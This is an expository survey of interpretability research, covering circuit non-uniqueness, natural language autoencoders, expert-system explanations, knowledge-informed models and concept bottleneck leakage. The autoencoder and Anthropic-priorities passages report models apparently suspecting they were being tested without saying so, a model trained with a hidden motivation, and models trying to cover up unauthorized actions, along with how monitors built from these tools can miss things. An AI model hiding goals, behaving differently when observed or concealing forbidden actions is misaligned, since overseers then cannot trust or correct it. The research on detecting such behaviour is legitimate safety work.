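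*Identifiability* is the question of whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and test each one. Several incompatible explanations passed the usual tests. Sometimes different parts of the network reproduced the same behaviour, as in the example with two neurons, and sometimes a single circuit fitted more than one account of what it was computing. For instance, the rule "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps.

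Toy networks might be unusual in this respect, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined language models from three families. The researchers took groups of neurons like those in Cammarata's demonstrations and tested every subset. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. An analyst could therefore understand every neuron and still have to choose which ones to credit for the answer.

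Explanations also vary with the analyst's methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to find and test a circuit, and the findings changed. The resulting circuits behaved differently when compared, so they were not just the same mechanism written in different ways. This matters most when somebody has to file an explanation with a regulator. For example, a lender could try several reasonable analyses of its model and submit the one in which the applicant's district plays no role.

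Non-uniqueness is a problem for claims of the form "this circuit is how the model does it", but much less of a problem for narrower claims. For example, suppressing the second green feature changed "green" to "red" on that prompt, and this remains true even if some other feature would have had the same effect. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting explanations that predict what a model will do or allow people to change it, without requiring that only one explanation qualify. A lender that wants to stop its model from using the manager's note needs an explanation that lets it do so, and it can test whether the change worked.

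### Translating activity into text

A dictionary of features still leaves a specialist with a lot to interpret. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to turn activations into sentences. They start with copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations $h$ and writes a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error:

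$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

$R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activations $\bar h$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation was missing from the reconstruction.

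This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that only they can read. To keep the text intelligible, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. They have to test separately whether a text is correct.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with a line ending in "rabbit". The text describing the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, a house and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common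 endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the activations influenced the rhyme, but it isn't evidence for the text's other claims, such as that the prompt contained a phrase about a white jacket.

Invented details of this kind are easy to catch when they concern the prompt, but claims about the model's unwritten reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the texts suggested that it suspected a test 16% of the time, though its written reasoning never mentioned this. The rate was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Because nobody can observe the true rate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check whether the measure moved in the expected direction. More realistic versions of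 the tests did produce fewer signs of suspicion, which supports the comparison between tests and ordinary use better than it supports any single percentage.

The texts have been most convincing as leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts repeatedly described the user as someone whose first language was not English, so the researchers searched the training data. They found questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Anyone could verify that finding without trusting the verbaliser.

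In a more controlled trial, an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model, without access to the training data that produced it. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other tools for examining the network. This is a real improvement, but the auditor still fails too often to certify that a model has no hidden motivation.

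### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

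One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get. Another is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their work without writing it out, even accurate text will cover less of what they do. Anthropic also needs to investigate particular incidents, including some in which models tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations usually depend on what drove one decision, a much smaller question than how the whole network works.

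Translating activity into text suits this kind of work because investigators can read the result directly and don't need to decide in advance which concept to look for. In May, Anthropic thought its method required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, since it generates hundreds of pieces of text for every activation. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use.

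Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the evidence from May supports this view. An alarming sentence may be made up, so someone has to confirm it by other means before acting on it. A lack of alarming sentences is harder to deal with, because there is nothing to follow up, and the part of the activations missing from the text could contain what the monitor was supposed to find.

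## Explicit knowledge and where it enters a learning system

Researchers use attributions, counterfactuals and translations of a network's activity to try to recover reasons from a finished model. They can also start from *explicit knowledge*, which people have stated separately from the training data, for example as an equation or a rule. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s consisted almost entirely of explicit knowledge. Their developers found that they were still not easy to explain, because even a complete list of rules left out many of the reasons.

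### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

When MYCIN asked a doctor a question about a patient, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces an exchange in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The first WHY brings up a rule linking this to whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. The second links that to whether the patient has received corticosteroids. The third shows that corticosteroids, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, are evidence for three kinds of bacteria. These answers are faithful because MYCIN printed the same rules it ran.

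Clancey wanted to teach medical students with these rules and was surprised at how little they explained. One of them reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." If a student asks why, MYCIN can only show the rule. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in growing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth. MYCIN's rules leave this reason out because the program doesn't need it to withhold the drug. But a doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for instance if no other drug would save the child.

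Other knowledge was hidden in the order of the checks within a rule. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, because the people who wrote them assumed that children are not alcoholics, but no rule stated this. MYCIN also tried its rules in the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason why it asked about one condition before another.

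When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Experts skip steps that are the same in every case. Wallis and Shortliffe noted that a novice may still need those steps, but MYCIN's explanations didn't depend on who was asking.

It isn't obvious how many of the missing steps to add. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could include the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, but most people are satisfied with much less detail. A justification can also be useful even if it is false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation for the low glucose.

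### Swartout's remedy

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program could translate its own code into English, showing, for example, that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when a patient's blood calcium was high. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and more senior trainees also wanted to know why a reduction was a good idea. The program could not explain this. Its programmers had needed that knowledge to write the code, but the code could run without it.

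Swartout's solution, called XPLAIN, was to have a second program write the dosing program and keep a record of how it did so. The second program started from two kinds of knowledge:

- *Facts about the domain.* Low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance. So does digitalis.
- *Principles for acting on facts.* If a finding can cause a danger that the drug can also cause, and the patient has that finding, give less of the drug.

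XPLAIN matched the principle to the facts to produce the instruction to reduce the dose when potassium is low. If a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, it used its record of that match to generate a few sentences about heart rhythm. Swartout (1983) adds that most of the principles would work for other drugs if someone replaced the facts.

XPLAIN could still give only reasons that somebody had written down, and if the facts were wrong, it would have justified a wrong dose just as fluently. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see such justifications as records of why people designed a rule as they did, rather than as objective proof that the rule is correct.

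### Four places to put knowledge

Most learned models have the opposite problem from MYCIN. They have plenty of data but no stated rules. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys attempts to combine data and knowledge. It includes only systems where the knowledge exists separately from the data and enters the system explicitly, so a lender that merely picks sensible input features would not count.

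Their classification depends on where the knowledge comes from, how people write it down and where it enters. It can come from the natural sciences, the social sciences, experts' experience or everyday facts, such as that birds have feathers. They found eight common ways of writing it down: algebraic equations, differential equations, logic rules, simulation results, knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), probabilistic relations, invariances (a rotated triangle is still a triangle) and human feedback. It can enter at four points:

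| Entry point | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Adding simulated street scenes in different weather |
| Hypothesis set | The functions that training can choose among | Connecting a network's nodes to match a set of logical rules |
| Learning algorithm | The procedure that fits the model | Penalising predictions that break a physical law |
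| Final hypothesis | The trained model | Rejecting or flagging predictions that break a known constraint |

People usually add knowledge to improve accuracy or to train with less data. Beckh and colleagues extended the scheme to explanation and found three routes. Researchers can put knowledge into the learning system at any of the four points, put it into the method that explains the model afterwards, or derive new knowledge from explanations and feed it back. For example, if a heatmap shows that a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, an expert can have the network retrained to ignore the watermark.

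Beckh and colleagues argue that the added knowledge often forms a separate, interpretable component, which makes the whole system more interpretable. They selected papers that claimed to improve explainability, so a paper's inclusion is not evidence that its claim is true. Any gain in interpretability depends largely on whether the component remains after training.

### A penalty for breaking a known relation

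A common way to add knowledge is to change what training tries to minimise. In a simplified form of the formula that von Rueden and colleagues give, the total to be minimised is

$$\sum_i [f(x_i) - y_i]^2 + \lambda P(f)$$

The first part is the data error, where $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for case $i$ and $y_i$ is the recorded outcome. $P(f)$ measures how badly the model violates a known relation, and $\lambda$ sets how much that violation counts.

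Suppose a hospital wants to predict the risk of a stroke from blood pressure, and its doctors are confident that the risk must not fall as pressure rises. In its records (the numbers are invented), 10% of patients with a pressure of 120 had a stroke, 20% of those at 140 and only 16% of those at 160. The hospital could use this penalty:

$$P(f) = \max(0, f(120) - f(140)) + \max(0, f(140) - f(160))$$

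Each term is zero if the predicted risk stays level or rises, and otherwise equals the size of the fall. If the model is free to choose any risk at each pressure, training gives these results:

| $\lambda$ | Risk at 120 | Risk at 140 | Risk at 160 | Data error | Penalty $P(f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

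With $\lambda = 2$ the model still violates the relation, because removing the rest of the fall would increase the data error by more than it would reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't use outcomes, so the hospital can apply it at pressures missing from its records, which is useful when data are scarce.

The relation may be wrong for the task. If doctors treat patients at 160 more aggressively, the treatment may lower their risk of stroke, much as it lowered the risk of death for the asthma patients in Lipton's pneumonia example. The penalty would then make the predictions less accurate for patients who receive the usual treatment, though perhaps closer to what would happen without that treatment.

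*Physics-informed networks* use the same idea with equations from physics, often differential equations. Suppose a network predicts the temperature $u(x,t)$ at position $x$ on a metal rod at time $t$. The heat equation requires the rate of change of the temperature to equal a constant $\alpha$ times the curvature of the temperature along the rod. The penalty adds up the squared mismatches at many points:

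$$P(u) = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} - \alpha \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}\right)^2_{(x_k,\,t_k)}$$

If the predicted temperature at some point is rising by 3 degrees a minute and the equation requires 2, that point adds 1 to the penalty. The computer can calculate both sides of the equation from the network, so it can check the equation where nobody has measured the temperature.

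Neither penalty makes the model much more interpretable. The penalty acts only during training, and it doesn't change the number of weights or give any of them a meaning. If $\lambda$ was large enough, a doctor can expect the predicted risk not to fall as blood pressure rises, at least over the range the hospital checked. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why the model gave two patients with the same blood pressure risks of 30% and 10%. An engineer who wants to understand why the rod cooled will learn more from the heat equation, which was already known before training, than from the network. An exception is when $\alpha$ is unknown and training estimates it, because the estimate has a physical meaning.

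Researchers don't seem to have relied on differential equations for explanation much. Beckh and colleagues found none among the papers in their 2023 survey.

### Networks wired after biological pathways

Explicit knowledge can stay visible in the finished model if it determines the model's structure. A *biological pathway* is a group of genes and other molecules that work together on some process, such as repairing DNA. Public databases list thousands of them, and researchers have built neural networks in which each of certain nodes stands for one pathway and receives signals only from its genes:

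$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i M_{ji} W_{ji} x_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of the node for pathway $j$, $x_i$ is a measurement of gene $i$, and $W_{ji}$ is a weight learned in training. $M_{ji}$ is 1 if gene $i$ belongs to pathway $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. After training, an attribution method scores the nodes. If the node named "DNA repair" scores highly, researchers tend to conclude that DNA repair matters for the disease.

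*Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, a review of such methods, explains why this conclusion is risky. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, regardless of the nodes' names. Suppose a gene that predicts whether a cancer will spread belongs to both "DNA repair" and "cell division". The network can make the same predictions by passing the gene's signal through either node. If the process that matters is missing from the database, the signal will pass through a node with some other name. The review recommends treating these interpretations as "suggestions rather than detection".

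#### Retraining the same network

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, tested how stable the scores are. They used P-NET, a prominent network with 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, which learned from 1,013 patients to predict whether prostate cancer had spread. They retrained it 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The predictions remained about as accurate, and many but not all nodes kept similar scores. In two of the six layers, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked only second in the retrained ones. The scores from another model, DTox, were far less stable, with correlations between pairs of training runs ranging from −0.98 to 0.98.

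Averaging the scores over many runs helps with this, but not with errors that every run shares. To look for such errors, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly. All nodes should have scored about the same, yet some consistently scored much higher because of their position in the wiring. When they shuffled the patients' outcomes, so that there was nothing real to learn, the scores again differed reproducibly between nodes, and nodes on many paths through the network tended to score highly.

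Their correction compares each node's score with its score on shuffled outcomes. The androgen receptor gene, known to be important in prostate cancer, scored far higher than its wiring would predict, while TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, scored lower. When they trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer, the correlations between scores for different cancers were 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They conclude that corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. I find this likely, although added noise would also lower the correlations. The androgen receptor result mainly shows that the scores agree with what biologists already believed.

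Researchers can also make the scores more repeatable by randomly switching off some of the pathway nodes during training, a technique called dropout. In *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 2,560 models on breast cancer data. The larger the proportion of nodes they switched off, the better the pathway scores agreed between runs, with a sharp rise between 70% and 80%. Beyond that point, the predictions got worse, the scores of different pathways became more alike, and the set of pathways that carried information about the cancer changed.

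Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a node represents what its name suggests. *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025) describes a model that kept relying on the same pathways when researchers changed its settings, while a rival model did not. This suggests that the settings don't explain the model's reliance on those pathways. But P-NET's scores were also reproducible on artificial data, where they reflected only how the network was connected.

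#### Replacing the pathways with random groups

If a network benefits from knowledge of biological pathways, it should perform worse when those pathways are replaced with random groups of genes. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 published models, keeping the number of connections the same. None performed significantly worse, and three performed significantly better. The benefit people had credited to biology may therefore have come from having fewer connections, which makes a network easier to train on data from few patients.

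Caranzano and colleagues also compared the genes that the models relied on. In one cancer model, 21 of the top 100 features were known to be related to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 when they were random. In a model of Alzheimer's disease, known Alzheimer's genes scored highly in both versions. So finding familiar disease genes does not show that the pathway wiring helped. But these comparisons were about genes and don't directly test what the pathway nodes represent. With random groups, a node labelled "DNA repair" would have no particular connection to DNA repair, and readers could not tell this from the model's accuracy.

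In other experiments, models built on real biological networks have outperformed those built on randomised ones. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* reports that using the true network of molecular interactions improved performance by an average of 24% over a randomised one (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 40.1%). The review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* reports that Pedersen and colleagues found P-NET performed clearly worse with random connections. The value of real wiring probably depends on the task, the database and what exactly the researchers randomise. Anyone who publishes such a model can compare it with a randomised version.

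Even a large gain in accuracy would not show that each node represents what it is named after. To show that, researchers would need to compare the node's output with something outside the model, such as a laboratory measurement of DNA repair in the same tumours. They would need to make the same kind of comparison for models that base their predictions on named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing.

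A model with a readable final step can still have earlier steps that are hard to interpret. Avelar and colleagues built a decision tree that sorts breast cancers into five subtypes using five pathway scores. Anyone can follow the tree, although it is less accurate than the full models. But each score comes from a separate small neural network, so a reader who follows every branch still has to trust that the scores measure what they are named for.

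### Recommendations that follow a knowledge graph

Beckh and colleagues describe two recommender systems from 2019 that follow links in a knowledge graph, connecting people's past choices to databases of facts. One searches for paths from a user to an item they haven't yet tried. For a film, a path might run from the user to a film they watched, to its director, and then to another film by the same director. A recurrent neural network rates the paths, and the ratings determine the recommendation. The other learns a weight for each type of path, such as "same director".

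Both systems are said to be explainable because every recommendation follows links that people can read. This is more than a penalty provides, since the path is part of the calculation. But the first system's path shows only that the two films share a director. The network that rates the path is still a black box, and it might have given a high rating because the second film is popular. Replacing the director link with a different one and checking whether the rating changes could test this. The second system is easier to interpret because its weights show how much each type of path contributes, although they don't show why people who like one film by a director would like another.

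### Knowledge in the explanation method

Knowledge can also improve an explanation without changing the model. LIME and marginal SHAP may test a model on altered inputs that are impossible in practice. *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan et al., 2025) addresses this by using domain knowledge to generate the altered inputs. For a model that classifies ship movements, changing each position at random would produce tracks that jump across the sea, while a generator constrained by how ships move would produce only tracks that a ship could sail.

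Cappuccio and colleagues also had experts help turn the raw data into more meaningful features before training. They tried the approach on ship movements and on predicting COVID-19 incidence, and explored using language models to help experts write the generators. They report that the altered inputs were more realistic and that the models agreed better with experts' reasoning. More realistic inputs remove a known source of error from the explanations. The better agreement is harder to interpret, because an explanation that agrees with experts is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

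One method of explaining an image model searches for the picture to which the network responds most strongly for a given class, such as "dog". Without further guidance, the search tends to produce a meaningless mosaic of fine detail. Researchers have therefore added penalties that favour smooth pictures, which makes the results easier to recognise. But if the network does respond to the mosaic, the smoother picture hides this.

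The same problem can arise when users restrict a counterfactual search to changes they consider feasible, an option in one method that Beckh and colleagues describe. If Wachter and colleagues had ruled out changes to race, the law students would have received more useful advice, but auditors could not have seen from the explanations that the model depended on race.

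## Models that predict through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts *concepts*, which are properties that people recognise, such as "striped chest" on a bird. It then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Its training data include the correct value for each concept. A network wired after biological pathways also has named nodes, but nothing in its training makes the node "DNA repair" match actual DNA repair.

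Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this older idea into a general recipe for neural networks. An encoder $g$ converts the input $x$ into concept values, and a predictor $f$, usually much simpler, converts those values into a label:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

"Concept Bottleneck Models" (2020) describes a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second model identifies birds in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. CUB has since become the standard test for concept bottleneck models.

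Suppose a model has to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows, and its predictor adds up points (the weights are invented):

points = 2 × striped chest + white throat − warm-coloured chest

Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model predicts a Savannah sparrow if the total is 2 points or more. In one photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the encoder detects the white throat but misses the stripes. The total is 1, so the model predicts Le Conte's. A user who can see the stripes changes that concept to 1, which adds 2 points, bringing the total to 3 and changing the prediction to Savannah. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*. The user needs to recognise stripes but doesn't need to know the species.

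### Independent, sequential and joint training

In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the concept values that people recorded. In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, including the mistakes. In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

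Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted label, $L_C$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the model trains almost like an ordinary network, and the units in its concept layer may not match the concepts they are named after.

Koh and colleagues compared all three with a network that ignored concepts:

| Training | Birds given the wrong species | Typical error in x-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) |
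|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. It did reduce it on the birds, although joint training recovered most of the loss. On the x-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the network without concepts.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, because its predictor had learned from recorded values.

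On the birds, corrections didn't help the joint model, which was the most accurate of the three without them. A version that passed concept values to the predictor in a different form responded better to corrections but got 22.4% of species wrong. On the x-rays, a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly less accurate when it received the true concepts. Its predictor had evidently learned to use the concept values for something other than what their names meant.

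### How a concept value can contain the answer

Savannah sparrows and song sparrows both have striped chests. Suppose a model must tell the two species apart using only the concept "striped chest". If the encoder gives every bird the correct value of 1, the predictor cannot distinguish them. But joint training might produce an encoder that outputs 0.9 for Savannah sparrows and 0.6 for song sparrows. Anything above 0.5 counts as "striped", so the concept accuracy is still 100%, and the predictor can separate the species perfectly by checking whether the value is above 0.75.

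This is *leakage*, which means the concept value contains information about the answer beyond what the concept's name means. Leakage undermines the explanation, because a user sees "striped chest: yes" for both birds and gets two different species for no visible reason. It also undermines corrections. Suppose the encoder misses the stripes on a song sparrow and outputs 0.3. The model still predicts a song sparrow, because 0.3 is below 0.75. If the user corrects the value to 1, the model wrongly predicts a Savannah sparrow.

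Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using *mutual information*, $I(A;B)$, which is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept leaks information about the label if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the encoder's value for concept $i$, $C_i$ is the true value and $Y$ is the label. If the two sparrows are equally common, the true value gives 0 bits of information about the species and the encoder's value gives 1 bit. A concept can also leak information about another concept, for instance if the value for "striped chest" reveals the colour of the throat.

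In real models, researchers can only estimate these quantities. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives each concept one score for the extra information it carries about the label and another for the extra information it carries about other concepts. It treats these scores as a measure of the risk of correcting that concept. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their estimates depended on which classifier they used. Their tests mostly used synthetic data, so it is less clear how well the measure works on real images.

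Researchers can also fit a new classifier to the concept values that users see and compare its accuracy with the model's own. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) did this for a concept embedding model, a popular variant that stores a long list of numbers for each concept but displays only one. The model identified 76.9% of birds correctly, while the new classifier identified 69.7%. The difference suggests that the model's predictions depend partly on numbers that users can't see.

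### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop treating all leakage as a fault. Concept lists are usually *incomplete*, meaning the input contains information about the label that the listed concepts don't capture. A model for recognising reptiles will do badly if "scales" is not on its list. Recording every useful concept is expensive, and nobody can foresee them all. If the missing information can't reach the predictor some other way, people may prefer a more accurate black box.

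On this view, leakage is *benign* if the leaked part supplies the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the error in the predicted label after all the concepts are set to their true values.

In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the CUB list to 22 concepts. An independent model that used only these identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values, trained with the new term, identified 73.3%. It predicted the concepts about as well and gained more from corrections. For each species, the two predictors shared on average 4.31 of their five largest weights, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Espinosa Zarlenga concludes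 that, by the measures researchers normally use, the leaky model was no less interpretable.

But these measures miss the leaky model's use of information outside the 22 named concepts. It must have used such information, because after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts correct. This information probably decided the species for many birds. The similarity of the largest weights doesn't rule this out, because 500 smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones.

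Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses the bird's species with the model's prediction. The 22 concepts may not be enough to determine the species, but in a strict model they do determine the prediction, even when it is wrong. Someone who mainly wants accurate identifications can reasonably accept the unnamed values. A lender that must give specific reasons for refusing credit would find them harder to accept, because one of the real reasons might have no name.

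### Corrections that make predictions worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. Even if the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly holds, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones can increase the error by any amount. The predictor has learned from concept values and unnamed values that occur together. A correction changes the concept value but not the unnamed ones, which can produce a combination unlike any in the training data.

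Users also rarely correct every concept, and a partial correction can make a prediction worse even without leakage. For example, under the earlier points formula, a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest but neither a white throat nor a warm-coloured chest has a true total of 2. If the encoder wrongly detects both missing features, the errors cancel out (2 + 1 − 1 = 2) and the prediction is still right. If the user then corrects only the throat, the total falls to 1 and the model wrongly predicts Le Conte's sparrow.

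Verghese and colleagues measured how often correcting concepts raises the average error across CUB. They trained models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and made corrections in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was higher at some point than with no corrections. The problem was worse when the list left out more information.

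They then added another term to penalise any single correction that increases the error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. Both percentages count any increase in error, however small. The worst increase along the way averaged 0.0054 on their error measure without the new term and 0.0004 with it. Correcting everything in a model trained with neither term increased the error by 0.0198. So partial corrections often increased the error, but usually not by much when averaged over many birds.

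Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep the unnamed values consistent with the corrections. Their model learns how concepts and unnamed values vary together. With one concept value $c$ and one unnamed value $r$, a correction from $c$ to $c'$ changes the expected value of $r$ to

$$r' = r + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}\,(c' - c)$$

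If the covariance is half the variance, raising the concept value by 2 raises the unnamed value by 1. Marcou and colleagues report that their model predicts better than competing models when the list is incomplete, and that corrections still work. However, users can't tell what the unnamed values mean.

### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from CUB, whose concept labels are unreliable. One crowd worker labelled each photograph, and the labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows are labelled "black wings", every photograph of a crow gets that label, even if the wings are out of view.

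Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the original ones only about 82% of the time. A model can score perfectly on the voted labels by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, without checking any of them in the photograph. Concept models match about 95% of the voted labels, so they must often predict what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows.

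Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original labels alone, without the photographs. The best identified 37.5% of birds correctly, whereas reported accuracies for concept models often exceed 70%. A concept model could legitimately do better than 37.5%, because the labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label leaves out details that a photograph shows. Still, the gap makes it doubtful that the named concepts account for most of the reported accuracy. Whether a list of concepts is complete also depends on which labels are used. Marcou and colleagues treat the full list of 112 concepts as complete because the voted labels identify every species, but the original labels for the same concepts are far from doing so.

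To find out where the rest of the accuracy came from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the photograph could affect each concept value. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the species from those values:

| Area that can affect a concept value | Concept accuracy (voted labels) | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
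| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about species therefore seems to have come from outside the patch. The drop doesn't measure this exactly, because a small patch also makes real attributes such as shape harder to detect, and the researchers had to use a different network.

Even with 33-pixel patches, the patch that determined a concept's value was often in the wrong place. For models trained on the voted labels, it was near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The values for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the head, which is a good clue to the species. Training on the original labels raised the share for body concepts to 46%.

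A different problem with the concept embedding model was that its displayed concept values would have given users little idea why its prediction changed. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's value fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

If the value for "striped chest" depends on the head, a user who corrects it after examining the chest also changes the predictor's evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly, so they don't show how much damage this does. They accept that some leakage may be useful, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

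### Concepts that other models name and label

Labelling photographs with concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer systems get both the concepts and the labels from other models. A language model lists properties of each class, such as "webbed feet" for ducks. A vision-language model, trained to match pictures with text, then scores how well each photograph fits each phrase.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the sensible concepts in such systems with random strings of letters or with terms from an article on Roman law. Models still classified more than 85% of photographs correctly on a dataset with 100 classes. One of the top "concepts" in the explanation for a picture was "jurisprudentes".

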